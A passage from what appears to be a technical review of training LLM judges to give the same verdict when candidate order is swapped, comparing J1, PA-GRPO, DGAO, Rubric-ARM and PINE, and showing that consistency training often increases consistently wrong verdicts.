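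| PA-GRPO on Llama, PreferenceBench | 76.3 → 79.8 | 8.8 → 7.4 | 82.2 → 86.2 |
| PA-GRPO on Llama, RewardBench | 61.5 → 62.3 | 15.4 → 20.4 | 70.9 → 71.0 |

Consistent errors increased in six of the seven comparisons. Average accuracy still rose in most of them, so the judges did more than settle flipped pairs at random. The exceptions are J1 on PPE, where more of the newly consistent pairs were wrong than right, and PA-GRPO on RewardBench, where nearly all of them were wrong. (The table leaves out PA-GRPO's JudgeBench results because the published accuracy is higher than its consistency figures allow.)

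This matters to a developer who uses swapping as a filter. Among the PPE pairs on which J1's verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, the share it got right fell from 64.5% to 61.7%. For PA-GRPO on RewardBench, that share fell from 80.0% to 75.3%. A flip is a sign that the judge is unsure, and training can stop the judge from flipping without correcting its mistake.

### Measuring consistent errors directly

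Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this hazard in *Towards Order Fairness* with the "overconfidence rate". They studied question answering, maths and sentiment classification, where the model reads several documents or worked examples in eight different orders. For each question, the overconfidence rate is the share of the eight answers that match the most common wrong answer. If three answers are right, four are wrongly "12" and one is wrongly "15", the rate is 4/8, or 50%. For a judge that must choose between two candidates, this rate equals the ordinary error rate, so the share of pairs it judges wrongly in both orders is more informative.

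The researchers fine-tuned three small models on five datasets, either with each question in one order or with all eight orders as separate examples. Training on all eight orders raised consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations, but it lowered accuracy in 14 and raised the overconfidence rate in all 15. For Qwen-2.5-3B on one set of maths problems, consistency rose from 78.0% to 83.2%, while accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8% and overconfidence rose from 51.2% to 64.9%. Overfitting may explain part of the lower accuracy and higher overconfidence, since these models trained on eight times as many examples, all from the same 2,000 questions.

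Their own method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The eight orders of a question form a group, and each answer's training signal is:

α × (group average − batch average) + (1 − α) × (own reward − group average)

The first term rewards groups whose answers are right, although Chu and colleagues describe it as a reward for stable groups. Eight identical wrong answers get no reward from it. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the group average cancels out and leaves half the difference between the answer's own reward and the batch average. The main version therefore rewards correctness with a different baseline from GRPO's and, unlike GRPO, keeps reinforcing correct answers to questions that the model already gets right in every order.

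DGAO raised accuracy in all 15 combinations and lowered overconfidence in 14. For Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA, a question-answering set, raising the group's weight, α, from 0.5 to 0.8 increased consistency from 84.7% to 87.5%, but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8% and raised overconfidence by about a point. With a high α, a wrong answer can get a positive signal because the rest of its group is right.

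### Random order without a reward for agreement

In Rubric-ARM, the system from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one 8-billion-parameter model writes a list of criteria for the request, and a second, the judge, uses the list to choose between two answers. Reinforcement learning trains the two models in turn. The answers appear in random order while the judge trains, but there is no reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

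The researchers tested the finished judge and several others with the answers in a fixed order, in reverse, and in random order. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following. The last column gives the gap between a judge's best and worst results across the three orderings, averaged over six tests.

| Judge | One fixed order | The reverse | Random order | Average gap, six tests |
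|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, based on Qwen | 50.4 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 67.2 | 70.8 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 1.3 |

The paper says the random order greatly reduces position bias, but it doesn't include a version trained without random ordering. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also writes criteria but was trained without reinforcement learning, had a gap of only 2.5 points. So most of the difference from RRM-7B must come from something else, possibly the written criteria.

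A small gap in accuracy between the two orders is also weak evidence that a judge ignores order. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first slot scores 50% in both orders, so its gap is zero. The J1 judge trained on both orders had a gap of 0.8 points on PPE Correctness, yet it changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the order was swapped.

Rubric-ARM still runs its judge in both orders when using it to train another model. For DPO, it keeps only the pairs with the same winner in both orders, and for online reinforcement learning, it averages the two verdicts.

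### Changing attention instead of training

PINE, the method from Wang and colleagues that changes how the model processes its prompt, needs no training and no known answers. It makes three changes to the transformer's attention:

1. Each answer can draw on the other, whichever comes first in the prompt. Within an answer, each word still draws only on earlier words.
2. The model calculates how strongly each answer attends to the others before it adds any information about position. It divides this score by the length of the answer it attends to, because without that step the position bias turned into a length bias.
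3. While the model processes an answer, it treats that answer as the last in the list and places the others by their scores, with the highest score nearest.

With two answers, X and Y, each is in effect last while the model processes it. None of these steps uses the original order. The proof that the output can't depend on that order requires the changes to apply in every layer and attention head. An older method blocks attention between the texts, which discards information and works poorly when the model has to write an answer.

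The proof for PINE covers moving blocks of text whose contents don't change. When two candidates are swapped, the letters stay in their slots, so a block that includes its letter changes from "A: X" to "B: X". PINE could therefore leave a preference for the letter A.

The extra computation grows as nk log k, where n is the length of the text and k is the number of blocks. When k is large, this is far less than running all k! orders, but with two answers, running both orders takes only one more call.

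Chu and colleagues tested PINE on Llama-3.2-3B. It lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on all five datasets, and its consistency ranged from 50% to 92%. Under the conditions of the proof, consistency should have been 100%, apart from rounding errors, so their implementation probably didn't meet those conditions.

### Separate judges and self-scoring

J1, J4R, PA-GRPO and Rubric-ARM are separate judges, and their tests mostly use answers from other models. DGAO doesn't involve judging. The closest case to self-scoring is a second J4R judge, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of its training pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B, so it learned partly on answers from its own starting model or a close relative. The share of JudgeBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 38.9% to 52.3%, but GPT-4o wrote the answers in those pairs.

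A model that scores its own summaries or advice usually has no known right answers to compare them with, so agreement is the only available reward. ConsistRM rewards a related kind of agreement, between repeated verdicts in a single order. A safer option is to train the judge on the model's own answers to questions that a program can check, then use it on other tasks. Results from the Qwen-based J4R judge give some support for this. Training only on maths and logic raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 62.7% on long answers to open questions and from 51.8% to 60.8% on summaries. The J4R judge that started from a stronger model also gained 2.7 points on summaries, but it lost 2.3 points on long answers and 5.4 on a test of helpfulness and safety.
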